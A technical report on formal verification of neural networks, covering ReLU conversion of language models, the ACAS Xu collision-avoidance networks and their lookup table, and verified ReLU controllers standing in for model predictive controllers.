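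Falcon and Llama were trained further on web text only, and both lost a little over a point on average. Falcon kept its score on trivia questions but dropped from 74.5 to 69.2 on predicting the last word of a passage. The original Llama's printed score of 69.9 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, is probably a misprint, because the model's printed average requires a score of about 56. If 69.9 were correct, Llama would have lost almost 15 points on that test.

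Larger models have not been easier to convert, so the loss in a small model is a poor guide to the loss in a larger one. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) compares Llama models with SiLU gates to versions with ReLU gates. The average over six tests was 3.1 points lower with ReLU at 7 billion parameters, 1.8 lower at 13 billion and 6.1 lower at 70 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 54.1 to 36.3.

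### Directly after the swap

Few papers report how well a converted model performs before refitting. Mirzadeh and colleagues plot accuracy during refitting and say that the model quickly recovers most of what it lost in the swap, but their text doesn't give the accuracy at the start. *CATS* (2024) proposes a rival method that sets small activations to zero, and compares the two methods without further training. Its own models performed close to the originals, while the ReLU conversions did worse, and the gap between the methods widened with model size.

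The clearest numbers come from a slightly different experiment. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) trained models with an activation function that switched at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs. It measured the loss on unseen text, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

| Activation in training and in use | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 3 billion parameters |
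|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mix in training, ReLU in use | 2.530 | 2.753 |
| Random mix, then ReLU for the last 5% of training and in use | 2.144 | 1.994 |

Replacing SiLU with ReLU without refitting did serious damage. A loss of 2.753 means that the probability assigned to the correct next token was, on geometric average, less than half of that in the model that used SiLU throughout. The last 5% of training, only about 2 to 4 billion tokens for these models, repaired nearly all of the damage. An abrupt swap might do more damage to a model trained purely with SiLU, since these models had already been trained with ReLU half the time.

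The random mix seems to have been essential to the good result. When Lomeli and colleagues trained with SiLU alone and then switched to ReLU, the model did no better than one trained with ReLU from the start. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports better results from switching after training with a smooth activation alone. After GELU was replaced with ReLU and the models were trained for one more pass through the data, they lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and some lost none. The proposed explanation is that ordinary training had already pushed most inputs below zero, where GELU returns values close to zero.

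The amount of retraining a conversion needs also depends on what else the engineer wants from it. The *ProSparse* version of Llama 2 trailed plainer conversions after 34.6 billion tokens and caught up only at 89 billion, about 4.5% of the original training. But much of that retraining went into raising the share of zero activations to 89%. An engineer who only wants a piecewise-linear network could leave out the penalty that encourages zeros and might need fewer tokens, though even 30 billion is a large training run.

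Most of these comparisons also lack a control, because the original model did not receive the same extra training. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) includes a control by training both ReLU conversions and unconverted copies of models with 370 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same 4 billion tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues made a similar comparison on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. After further training, Falcon scored 27.7% with GELU and 27.9% with ReLU. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their similarity is weak evidence that the swap did no harm.

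### What current open models use

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes gated blocks with smooth activations (SiLU or GELU) as the predominant design, citing the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) also report that recent designs have largely converged on gated blocks, and they credit SiLU with small but consistent benefits over ReLU. They nevertheless trained models with ReLU gates from the start. With a mild penalty on activations, more than 99% were zero and performance hardly suffered. Their software used the zeros to run models up to 20.5% faster.

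The main exception is NVIDIA's Nemotron family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open model with 31.6 billion parameters that uses squared ReLU, $\max(x,0)^2$, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the family to 550 billion. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of the feed-forward activations were zero in an earlier Nemotron model with 8 billion parameters. *Training nGPT* (2026) found that squared ReLU's training loss fell behind SwiGLU's as models grew, by up to 1%, although SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower.

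Squared ReLU only partly helps a verifier. It is zero for negative inputs but quadratic for positive ones, so even these models would need another activation swap before their feed-forward blocks were piecewise linear.

### Changed answers behind a steady average

Nobody appears to have published how many individual answers change when a language model is converted to ReLU, or how conversion affects calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) or refusals of harmful requests. The conversion studies compare only total scores. If $b$ is the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and $h$ is the share that go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $h-b$, but the share of changed answers is at least $h+b$.

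A drop in total score gives only the minimum number of correct answers that a converted model lost. ReluLLaMA, a plain ReLU conversion of Llama 2 7B that Song, Han and colleagues tested for comparison, scored 5.8% on GSM8K against the original's 13.0%, so it must have failed more than half of the problems that the original solved. Its average over all tests was only 0.3 points lower, because a gain of almost nine points in reading comprehension offset this loss and others.

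The closest direct evidence is about compression, which makes a model smaller, often by storing its weights with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed models usually stayed within 2% of the original's accuracy, but that 5% or more of the answers often changed, with a maximum of 13.6%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published evaluations and found 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those, one model was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of the questions. In the most extreme case, out of 198 answers, 34 went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

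A general measure of the difference between two models doesn't replace a count of how often their most probable next tokens differ, because the relation between the two depends on the text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 altered models with their originals on the same texts. The number of changed tokens rose predictably with the distance between the models' probabilities, but the same average distance corresponded to fewer changes on GSM8K than on ordinary prose.

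ReLU conversion could change more answers than compression does, because refitting alters weights throughout the network. It could also weaken refusals if the original model learned them late in training and the refitting data contains only general text. An engineer can easily test both guesses by giving the original and converted models the same questions and counting how often their decisions match.

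### The largest networks with proofs

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows how large a network current tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear operations. The tools had to prove that changes to anywhere from one pixel to the whole image would not alter the classification. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties. It calculates bounds on each unit and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

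Parameter count alone is a crude guide to how hard a network is to verify. On a classifier with 3.6 million parameters, the same tool settled 177 of 200 questions within the time limit, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 38. In a separate study of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, it ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 questions, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. The competition's two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties about very small changes to images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, and this set has too few false properties to test whether ACT's proofs are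 reliable.

A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of the largest of these image classifiers and 90,000 times the size of the vision transformers. The number of bends is as much of an obstacle as the size. The 3-billion-parameter model of Lomeli and colleagues has 36 layers with 11,008 gates each, or nearly 400,000 for every token. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but running this model on a text of 1,000 tokens would involve almost 400 million.

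Sparsity might make some of those gates harmless if they stay off throughout the region. But the published sparsity figures give the share of zeros for one input at a time, and a gate that is off for one input may be on for another in the same region.

The closest the competition came to testing a language model was a pair of small classifiers that used one to process their inputs. The language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which each classifier, a network with 128 ReLUs, sorted into one of two classes. One classifier was meant to detect when users asked whether they were talking to a machine. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions about the classifiers, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover the classifiers but not the language model.

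## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks in place of a certified table

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, takes its advice from a very large lookup table, and researchers have trained small networks to replace that table. These networks replace a table rather than a smooth network, and they used ReLU from the start, so no activations were swapped. The case does test the other part of the proposal, which is to run the network that the verifier analysed. Because the table has finitely many entries, engineers can count exactly how often the network's output differs from it.

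### Forty-five networks for one table

ACAS Xu issues advice once a second, based on seven inputs. Five describe the encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the system's previous advice. The output is one of five horizontal advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no manoeuvre, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

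The designers computed the table in advance from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop. For each combination of inputs, it holds the expected cost of every advisory, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, put the table's size at over 2 GB, and Pagetti (2023) puts it at 4 GB. By comparison, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, mention a current flight management computer with 512 MB of memory.

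Kyle Julian and colleagues compressed the table into 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a cost for each advisory. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB. They are public, and verification researchers still use them as a benchmark. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) is one example.

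### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on these networks. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can hold together. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It repairs these violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest. Reluplex took at most 93 seconds on each of eight simple problems. Gurobi, a general solver working on a MILP encoding, solved three of the eight and failed to finish the others within four hours.

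The main experiment tested ten properties.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | False for 35, proved for 1 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder close and directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
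| 5, 6, 9 and 10. One particular advisory throughout a given region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | False |

Katz and colleagues judged the failures of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real fault. On the counterexample input, the network's advice differed from the table's, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining.

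These proofs fall far short of showing that the networks agree with the table. Property 3, for instance, covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the intruder almost straight ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, and both aircraft near top speed. This region makes up about one part in 40 million of the volume of a network's input range. Volume is a crude measure, since the region is one of the more dangerous parts of the range. But even there, any of the four turns satisfies the property, whereas the table specifies which one to make.

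In one respect the proofs are stronger than a comparison with the table, because they also cover the inputs that lie between table entries.

### How often the networks disagree with the table

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports measured agreement for five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory. It separates the table entries that advise "clear of conflict" from those that require a turn.

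| Network | Agreement where the table advises "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

An overall average would hide this difference, because most entries require no manoeuvre. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, de Grancey and colleagues, 2021) reports that 95% of the advisories at distances above 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict". A program that never advised a turn would therefore score 95% there.

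The low figures may overstate the danger. A weak right turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement, just as "clear of conflict" in place of a turn does. Boniol and colleagues also don't say whether they tested each network only on entries with its own value of the time to loss of separation. If they included other values, for which the system would have used a different network, the true agreement is higher. The networks also come from an early prototype, while the industry standard for ACAS Xu dates from 2020, so the table may have changed after the training. When other groups trained and tested networks on the same table, overall agreement was 95% or more.

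Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten Reluplex properties on the table itself. They found that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories, and they conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the table. This conclusion needs some qualification, because properties 1 and 2 depend on the costs, and the compressed tables they analysed store only the best advisory. In addition, properties 5 and 7 failed only for previous advisories on which Katz and colleagues had tested no network.

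Even so, the result shows that a property and the table can conflict as specifications. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The table violates it when the previous advice was a right turn, so any network that satisfied the property there would have to disagree with the table. The small alarm network had the same problem, since no surrogate could both satisfy its safety property and copy all the original's decisions. A verifier cannot determine whether the property or the table should take priority, so a person has to decide.

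### Storing the exceptions

If the table has priority, one solution is to keep the network and store the table's advice for every input where the network is wrong. Engineers call these stored exceptions a safety net. A small program first checks whether the current input is among them. If it is, the program returns the stored advice. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Damour and colleagues built one by proof. They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries. For each box $b$ they required

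$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(b)\subseteq\text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(b),$$

which means that the network, at any point in the box, may only give advice that the table gives for that box. For 87% of the boxes the table allows a single advisory, so a proof fixes the network's advice completely. In the others, which lie on the boundaries between advisories, the network can choose among the allowed advisories and can switch between them at a different place from the table.

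Christensen and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast approximate verifier, which took about 15 minutes per network design. They then ran Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided, which took 48 to 63 hours. Any box without a proof went into the safety net. For two of the designs, they report 95.4% and 95.8% agreement with the table, and safety nets of only 162 kB and 39 kB.

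The analysis covered only the case where both aircraft have fixed speeds and no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case. Covering all speeds would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need at least eight months for each design, though the work is easy to divide among computers. Boniol and colleagues cite a later estimate that networks with a safety net would take up about 65 MB, with one input still fixed.

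Christensen and colleagues tested networks exhaustively instead of using proof, running each one on every entry of its table and storing the entries it got wrong. They worked on HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems that imitate horizontal and vertical collision avoidance on a reduced scale. HCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
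| Table entries in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average share of entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every entry, however poor the network is, because a worse network only means more exceptions. Christensen and colleagues designed the system to fit the guidance of EASA, the European aviation regulator.

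The networks save no memory on problems the size of HCAS and VCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X table needs, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller problems. Because the safety nets return only an advisory, not its cost, a plain list with one byte per entry would do the same job. It would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, respectively less than half and less than a sixth of the sizes in the table. A more compact format for the exceptions could bring VCAS down to an estimated 20 MiB, but nine advisories fit into four bits, so the plain list could also be halved to 17.4 MiB. The networks might save memory on the full problem, for which Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion entries per horizontal network. However, they warn that a full-size safety net would also be considerably larger than theirs.

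### ReLU against GELU

In the same study, Christensen and colleagues compared piecewise-linear activations (ReLU and LeakyReLU) with a smooth one (GELU). They trained networks of four depths and five widths, with two ways of presenting the answers, and trained each combination five times. The ReLU networks typically left the fewest exceptions, and their results depended less on choosing the right depth and width. GELU also varied more between training runs. The paper shows these results only in plots. It claims a "clear and consistent superiority" for ReLU in one place and, more cautiously, that ReLU matches or outperforms the others in another.

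They attribute this to the best advisory changing in abrupt steps, which suits a function with bends better than a smooth one. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, GELU might still do better in a network that has to reproduce a smoothly varying quantity. The comparison also used networks trained from scratch, so it is not evidence about what happens when ReLU replaces GELU in a finished network. The result supports starting with ReLU for a new controller that chooses among a few actions.

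What the networks were trained to output made a larger difference. Networks that learned only which advisory was best left far fewer exceptions than networks that learned all the costs, at least ten times fewer in the smaller designs. However, they do not provide the costs, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders because it combines the costs from all of them before choosing an advisory. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add that the costs also help the system cope with uncertain measurements.

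### Rounding the input and checking every state

Jia and Rinard propose to change what the network receives. Before the network runs, a short program rounds each input to the nearest value in the table's grid. If $q$ is the rounding and $f$ the network, the system computes

$$f^q(x)=f(q(x)).$$

The inputs can still take any value, but the network receives only finitely many combinations. To verify a property, an engineer runs the network on all of them and checks the outputs.

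The owners of the original training data withheld it for regulatory reasons, so the researchers extended the open-source HCAS to several speeds and trained two networks on one part of the resulting table. Running the smaller network, with five hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, on all 860,672 grid points took 0.38 seconds on one processor core. The larger one, with seven layers of 100, took 0.87 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 0.6 seconds to check property 9 on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger one. Enumerating the grid took only about twice as long on the larger network, and the outputs from a single run can be used to check any number of properties.

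An engineer still has to choose the right points for each property. Property 9 covers intruder directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and Jia and Rinard checked it on the 60 grid points inside that region. But a direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which lies outside it. By their definition, the check must include all 90 points to which an input in the region can round. The omission is easy to fix because the full run covers all 860,672 points anyway.

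Enumeration also works for any activation function, because it only requires running the network. An engineer whose smooth network has few inputs could therefore round the inputs and keep tanh or GELU, without needing a piecewise-linear surrogate. If the engineer runs the deployed program on every rounded input, the check also covers that program's rounding errors.

The method takes too long when there are many inputs. Five inputs with 41 values each give 116 million combinations, which the smaller network could process in less than a minute at the speed Jia and Rinard measured. Ten such inputs would take about 190 years.

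Rounding the inputs to the grid doesn't by itself make a network agree with the table. The two networks' advisories matched the table's at 96.87% and 98.54% of the points, leaving about 27,000 and 12,600 disagreements. Christensen and colleagues also round the inputs, but they store exceptions that remove this kind of error.

### From correct advice to avoided collisions

Neither the ten properties nor agreement with the table guarantees that the aircraft stay apart. Each piece of advice changes the flight path, which changes the network's next input. Proving that the aircraft won't collide therefore requires modeling the aircraft and the network together over many seconds.

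In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Clavière, Asselin and colleagues attempted such a proof for the 45-network system. They assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and the same altitude, and that the intruder flew straight. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved that no collision could occur from 90.3% of the possible starting positions and headings. Their method was inconclusive for the remaining 9.7% because it overestimates where the aircraft can go.

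Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, allowed the speeds to vary and found collisions. They rounded the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds, then worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, to see whether the system's advice could have led there. This usually produced a counterexample in less than a minute. Replaying the counterexample without the rounding also led to a collision, even with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that never changed course. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back towards that path.

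Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Developers had tested the original system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. For aircraft on course to lose their vertical separation, that many simulated encounters contained on average 0.07 collisions.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster. The proof took 32 minutes and does not extend to the same networks without rounding, so anyone relying on it has to run the rounded version. This report proposes the same approach, but with piecewise-linear activations instead of rounding.

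They did not run the table on the same encounters, so their results don't establish that the networks are worse than the table. Several counterexamples involve a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, and a perfect copy of the table might fail there too. One collision does look like the networks' fault. Shortly before it, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advice jumped from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

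### An exact copy without a network

Boniol and colleagues store the table as binary decision diagrams instead of using a network. These diagrams are flowcharts of yes/no questions about the binary digits of the input. Where two parts of a flowchart lead to the same answers, the diagram includes only one of them. Neighbouring table entries usually contain the same advice, so many parts can be merged.

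There are five tables, one for each previous advisory, and each has nearly 90 million entries. Thirty binary digits are enough to identify an entry. Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, which helps similar regions to merge. For one table, asking the questions in a better order also reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

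The finished diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for each original table. Much of the saving comes from leaving out the costs. Boniol and colleagues estimate that a table without costs would take about 94 MB, which is still 34 to 52 times the size of a diagram. They quote 65 MB for networks with a safety net, more than 20 times the size of a diagram. On a small embedded computer, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and a network took 514, both far below the one second available.

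The diagrams reproduce the table's advice exactly, and Boniol and colleagues confirmed this by running the generated C code on every entry. The diagrams also make properties easy to check. The engineer writes a property as another diagram, and a standard operation finds every entry that violates it. A property can relate inputs to each other, for example by requiring that the intruder be slower than the aircraft.

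For a single intruder, this leaves little reason to use a network on this table. With several intruders, the diagrams don't work because they contain no costs. Adding the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. A network trained on the costs approximates them without being any larger.

### Between the grid points

Checking a network against every entry in the table guarantees its advice only at those entries. A network that receives raw sensor values may agree with the table at distances of 3,000 and 4,000 feet but still give different advice at 3,400 feet, because the order of the costs it computes can change and then change back between the two points. Katz and colleagues raise the same objection to verification methods that test a finite set of points.

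Rounding removes this possibility, because the network never receives the value 3,400. The guarantee then covers every input, but it only ensures that the system gives the advice of the nearest table entry. In the HCAS grid, directions are 9 degrees apart, and the distances next to 5,000 feet are 4,000 and 7,000. The system therefore treats an intruder at 5,900 feet as if it were at 5,000. That 900-foot error is larger than the 500-foot separation below which these studies count a collision.

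According to Christensen and colleagues, the original system interpolates, which means that it blends the costs of neighbouring entries before choosing the cheapest advisory. (Boniol and colleagues describe a system that looks up the nearest entry. If they are right, rounding changes nothing.) Suppose "clear of conflict" costs 9 at 3,000 feet and 2 at 4,000, while a turn costs 3 and 4. A fraction $t$ of the way from the first distance to the second, the blended costs are

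$$9-7t\quad\text{and}\quad 3+t.$$

They are equal at $t=0.75$, so the interpolating system advises a turn up to 3,750 feet. The rounding system stops at 3,500 feet, so for the 250 feet in between it advises "clear of conflict" where the original would advise a turn.

Interpolation can even produce advice that neither neighbouring table entry gives. Suppose a left turn has a cost of 0 at one entry and 10 at the next, a right turn has 10 and 0, and "clear of conflict" has 4 at both. Halfway between the entries, both turns have a cost of 5, so "clear of conflict" has the lowest cost and becomes the advice. The rounding system never gives that advice here, and the box proofs of Damour and colleagues would not allow it, since they accept only advice that the table gives for the box. A network that copied the interpolating system perfectly would therefore fail their test at this point.

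Agreement with the table doesn't show which behaviour is safer, because safety depends on the aircraft's flight paths. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest entry gave effective advice, but simulations can miss rare collisions.

Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for the continuous input space to future work. Without rounding, such a guarantee requires proofs over whole regions, like those of Damour and colleagues. ReLU still helps with these proofs, because Reluplex and Planet could decide boxes that the approximate verifier had left undecided.

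## Controllers replaced by verified piecewise-linear or tree policies

Some control engineers verify a substitute for their controller and then run only the substitute. In one line of work, a ReLU network replaces a predictive controller, which is an optimisation program rather than a smooth network. In another, a decision tree replaces a neural network. Neither swaps a network's activations, but both show what changes when a substitute controls a system and each of its outputs affects its next input.

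### A network in place of an optimiser

A predictive controller uses a model of the system it steers. At every time step, it finds the sequence of actions that minimizes the predicted value of an objective function within limits such as a maximum current. It carries out the first action, then plans again from the new state.

Model predictive control solves an optimization problem at every time step, which can take too long on a small chip. If the model is linear and the costs are quadratic, the best action is a piecewise-linear function of the state, so engineers can compute it in advance. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of constraints, as Li and You (2026) note in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear and can approximate the function with much less memory. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification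 of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cite a system with two state variables for which a network cut the memory from 518 kB to 17 kB and the time per step from 12.9 to 1.5 milliseconds.

The network's actions differ slightly from the optimiser's, and the effects can build up. Suppose each error shifts the state by at most $d$, and the controlled system multiplies any existing deviation by $r$ at each step. The total deviation then has the same kind of bound as the mismatch in a deep network, with time steps in place of layers. An action error that is harmless in one system can be harmful in another, because the bound depends strongly on $r$. It never exceeds $10d$ if $r$ is 0.9, but reaches about $1{,}160d$ after 50 steps if $r$ is 1.1.

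### Stability from the worst-case error

Schwan and colleagues start from a predictive controller $\psi_1$ that is known to be stable, and a network $\psi_2$ that imitates it. The largest difference between their actions over a region $X$ is

$$\gamma=\max_{x\in X}\|\psi_1(x)-\psi_2(x)\|_\infty .$$

This is the transfer gap, with an optimiser in the role of the smooth original. If the system moves from state $x$ to $Ax+Bu$ under action $u$, then running the network has the same effect as running the optimiser with a disturbance $w$ added to its action:

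$$x^{+}=Ax+B\,(\psi_1(x)+w),\qquad \|w\|_\infty\le\gamma .$$

Engineers can design a predictive controller to withstand every disturbance up to some size $\hat\gamma$ by planning with limits slightly tighter than the real ones. The stability condition is then $\gamma\le\hat\gamma$. If it holds, the system respects its limits and the state converges to a small set around the target. Inside that set, Schwan and colleagues switch from the network to a linear rule, which brings the state to the target itself.

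They calculate $\gamma$ exactly by mixed-integer programming. The network needs one binary variable per ReLU, as before. The optimiser fits into the same program because an optimal plan satisfies a set of linear equations and, for each limit, either reaches the limit or is not influenced by it. One binary variable per limit encodes that choice.

Their case study is a converter that lowers a DC voltage. The state is a current and a voltage, and the action is a duty cycle between 0 and 1. The target is 5 volts and 0.05 amperes, with upper limits of 7 volts and 0.2 amperes. They designed the predictive controller to withstand disturbances of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 ReLUs on 5,000 of its decisions. The worst-case difference between the network and the predictive controller was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so the condition holds wherever the predictive controller can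 find a plan. The proof applies to a linearised model of the converter.

### Stability without a close match

Their second method doesn't require $\gamma$ to be small. It uses the predictive controller's optimal cost $J^*(x)$ as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. With $x$ measured from the target, the solver checks that

$$J^*(Ax+B\psi_2(x))-J^*(x)\le-\varepsilon\|x\|^2$$

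for some positive $\varepsilon$ and every $x$ in the region.

Schwan and colleagues applied this method to another substitute for the converter, which imitated a predictive controller designed without a margin for disturbances. The substitute's action differed from the controller's by up to 0.24, almost a quarter of the full range, but the solver still proved that the substitute was stable.

Even if the cost falls at each step, a state in the region can move to a lower-cost state outside it, where the proof does not cover the next step. Schwan and colleagues therefore look for a set of the form $J^*(x)\le c$ that lies entirely inside the region. The state cannot leave such a set, because leaving would require the cost to rise. For the converter, the set they could guarantee was much smaller than the region where the controller probably works.

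The direct check can prove convergence to the target when error bounds cannot. On a simple test system, an earlier method required a worst-case error below 0.001, and none of the networks met that threshold. The direct check proved convergence for most of them, including very small ones. But the time to compute the worst-case error grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons, and the direct check also needs a binary variable for every neuron.

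Li and You derive how large a ReLU network must be for a given accuracy. If the optimiser already uses the maximum allowed action, any upward error in the network's output breaks the limit, so they move the training targets slightly inside the limits, by enough to absorb the largest error. This requires no extra computation while the controller runs, but engineers still have to train a network that achieves the required accuracy everywhere.

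### Controllers on hardware

Schwan and colleagues ran the controller with the error of 0.24, not the ReLU network, on a physical converter. Like the ReLU network, this controller is piecewise linear, but its middle layer solves an optimisation problem with three variables. The design came from *Embedded PWM Predictive Control of DC-DC Power Converters Via Piecewise-Affine Neural Networks*, which had tested it without a stability proof. The controller ran 10,000 times a second on an inexpensive STM32L476 microcontroller, and each calculation took 22.0 to 27.5 of the 100 microseconds available. The converter started up within its limits and settled in 2.33 milliseconds.

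A ReLU network with a stability proof ran on a small two-wheeled balancing robot in *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025). It replaced a predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's Raspberry Pi 3 B+. The network had 38 ReLUs, including two that kept the motor voltage within limits, and ran 100 times a second.

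Detailleur and colleagues describe each ReLU without a binary variable. If $z$ is its input and $y$ its output, then

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y(y-z)=0 .$$

They then search for a Lyapunov function whose decrease they can write as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. This proves that the linearised robot returns to its balanced position from any state in a certain region. They had designed the predictive controller to tolerate errors of up to 0.075 volts from the network, and in the recorded runs the error generally stayed below that. The proof doesn't depend on this figure, because they analyse the network directly.

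The robot held its position better with the network than with a standard linear controller, with an average error of 1.68 cm instead of 2.79 cm. However, it rocked more, and the error in its tilting speed nearly doubled. Based on the published matrix that bounds it, the certified region extends only about 1.6 cm from the target position. Every run started inside this region, but the robot strayed up to 4.6 cm from the target in the balancing runs. In the linear model, a state that starts inside the region never leaves it, so the excursions must come from something the model omits, such as play in the gears or errors in the estimated state. The proof therefore does not explain why the robot recovered.

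Neither hardware study states what number format the controller used, so the implementation gap remains open for both.

Small tanh networks can also run on such chips. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) trained them to balance a pole on a cart and fly a quadrotor at 50 and 100 steps per second, and tested them on physical machines. Each calculation took 10 to 259 microseconds on a 128 MHz microcontroller. Their statistical guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the probability of breaking a limit stays below a chosen value, provided that real conditions follow the distribution used in the simulations. They warn that compressing a network afterwards invalidates this guarantee. Replacing its activation functions would also invalidate it.

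Another kind of guarantee comes from a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state. The controller must choose actions that keep this number on the safe side of a threshold. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact condition for ReLU barriers, so a solver can refute a faulty one as well as prove a correct one. *Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a compiler that turns barrier networks into C++ code for embedded use, but its ReLU examples were not verified. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) gives a reason to keep smooth barriers. It reports proofs for tanh networks, which were chosen because tanh consistently gave the largest safe regions.

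A barrier that meets its condition at nearly every state can still fail over a whole flight. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), a quadrotor's barrier met its condition at 99.1% of the tested states near hover and at least 99.9% of those elsewhere. With only the barrier and the optimiser that enforces it, 5 of 576 runs ended in a collision. Adding a check with a fallback prevented all five collisions.

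### Extracting a decision tree

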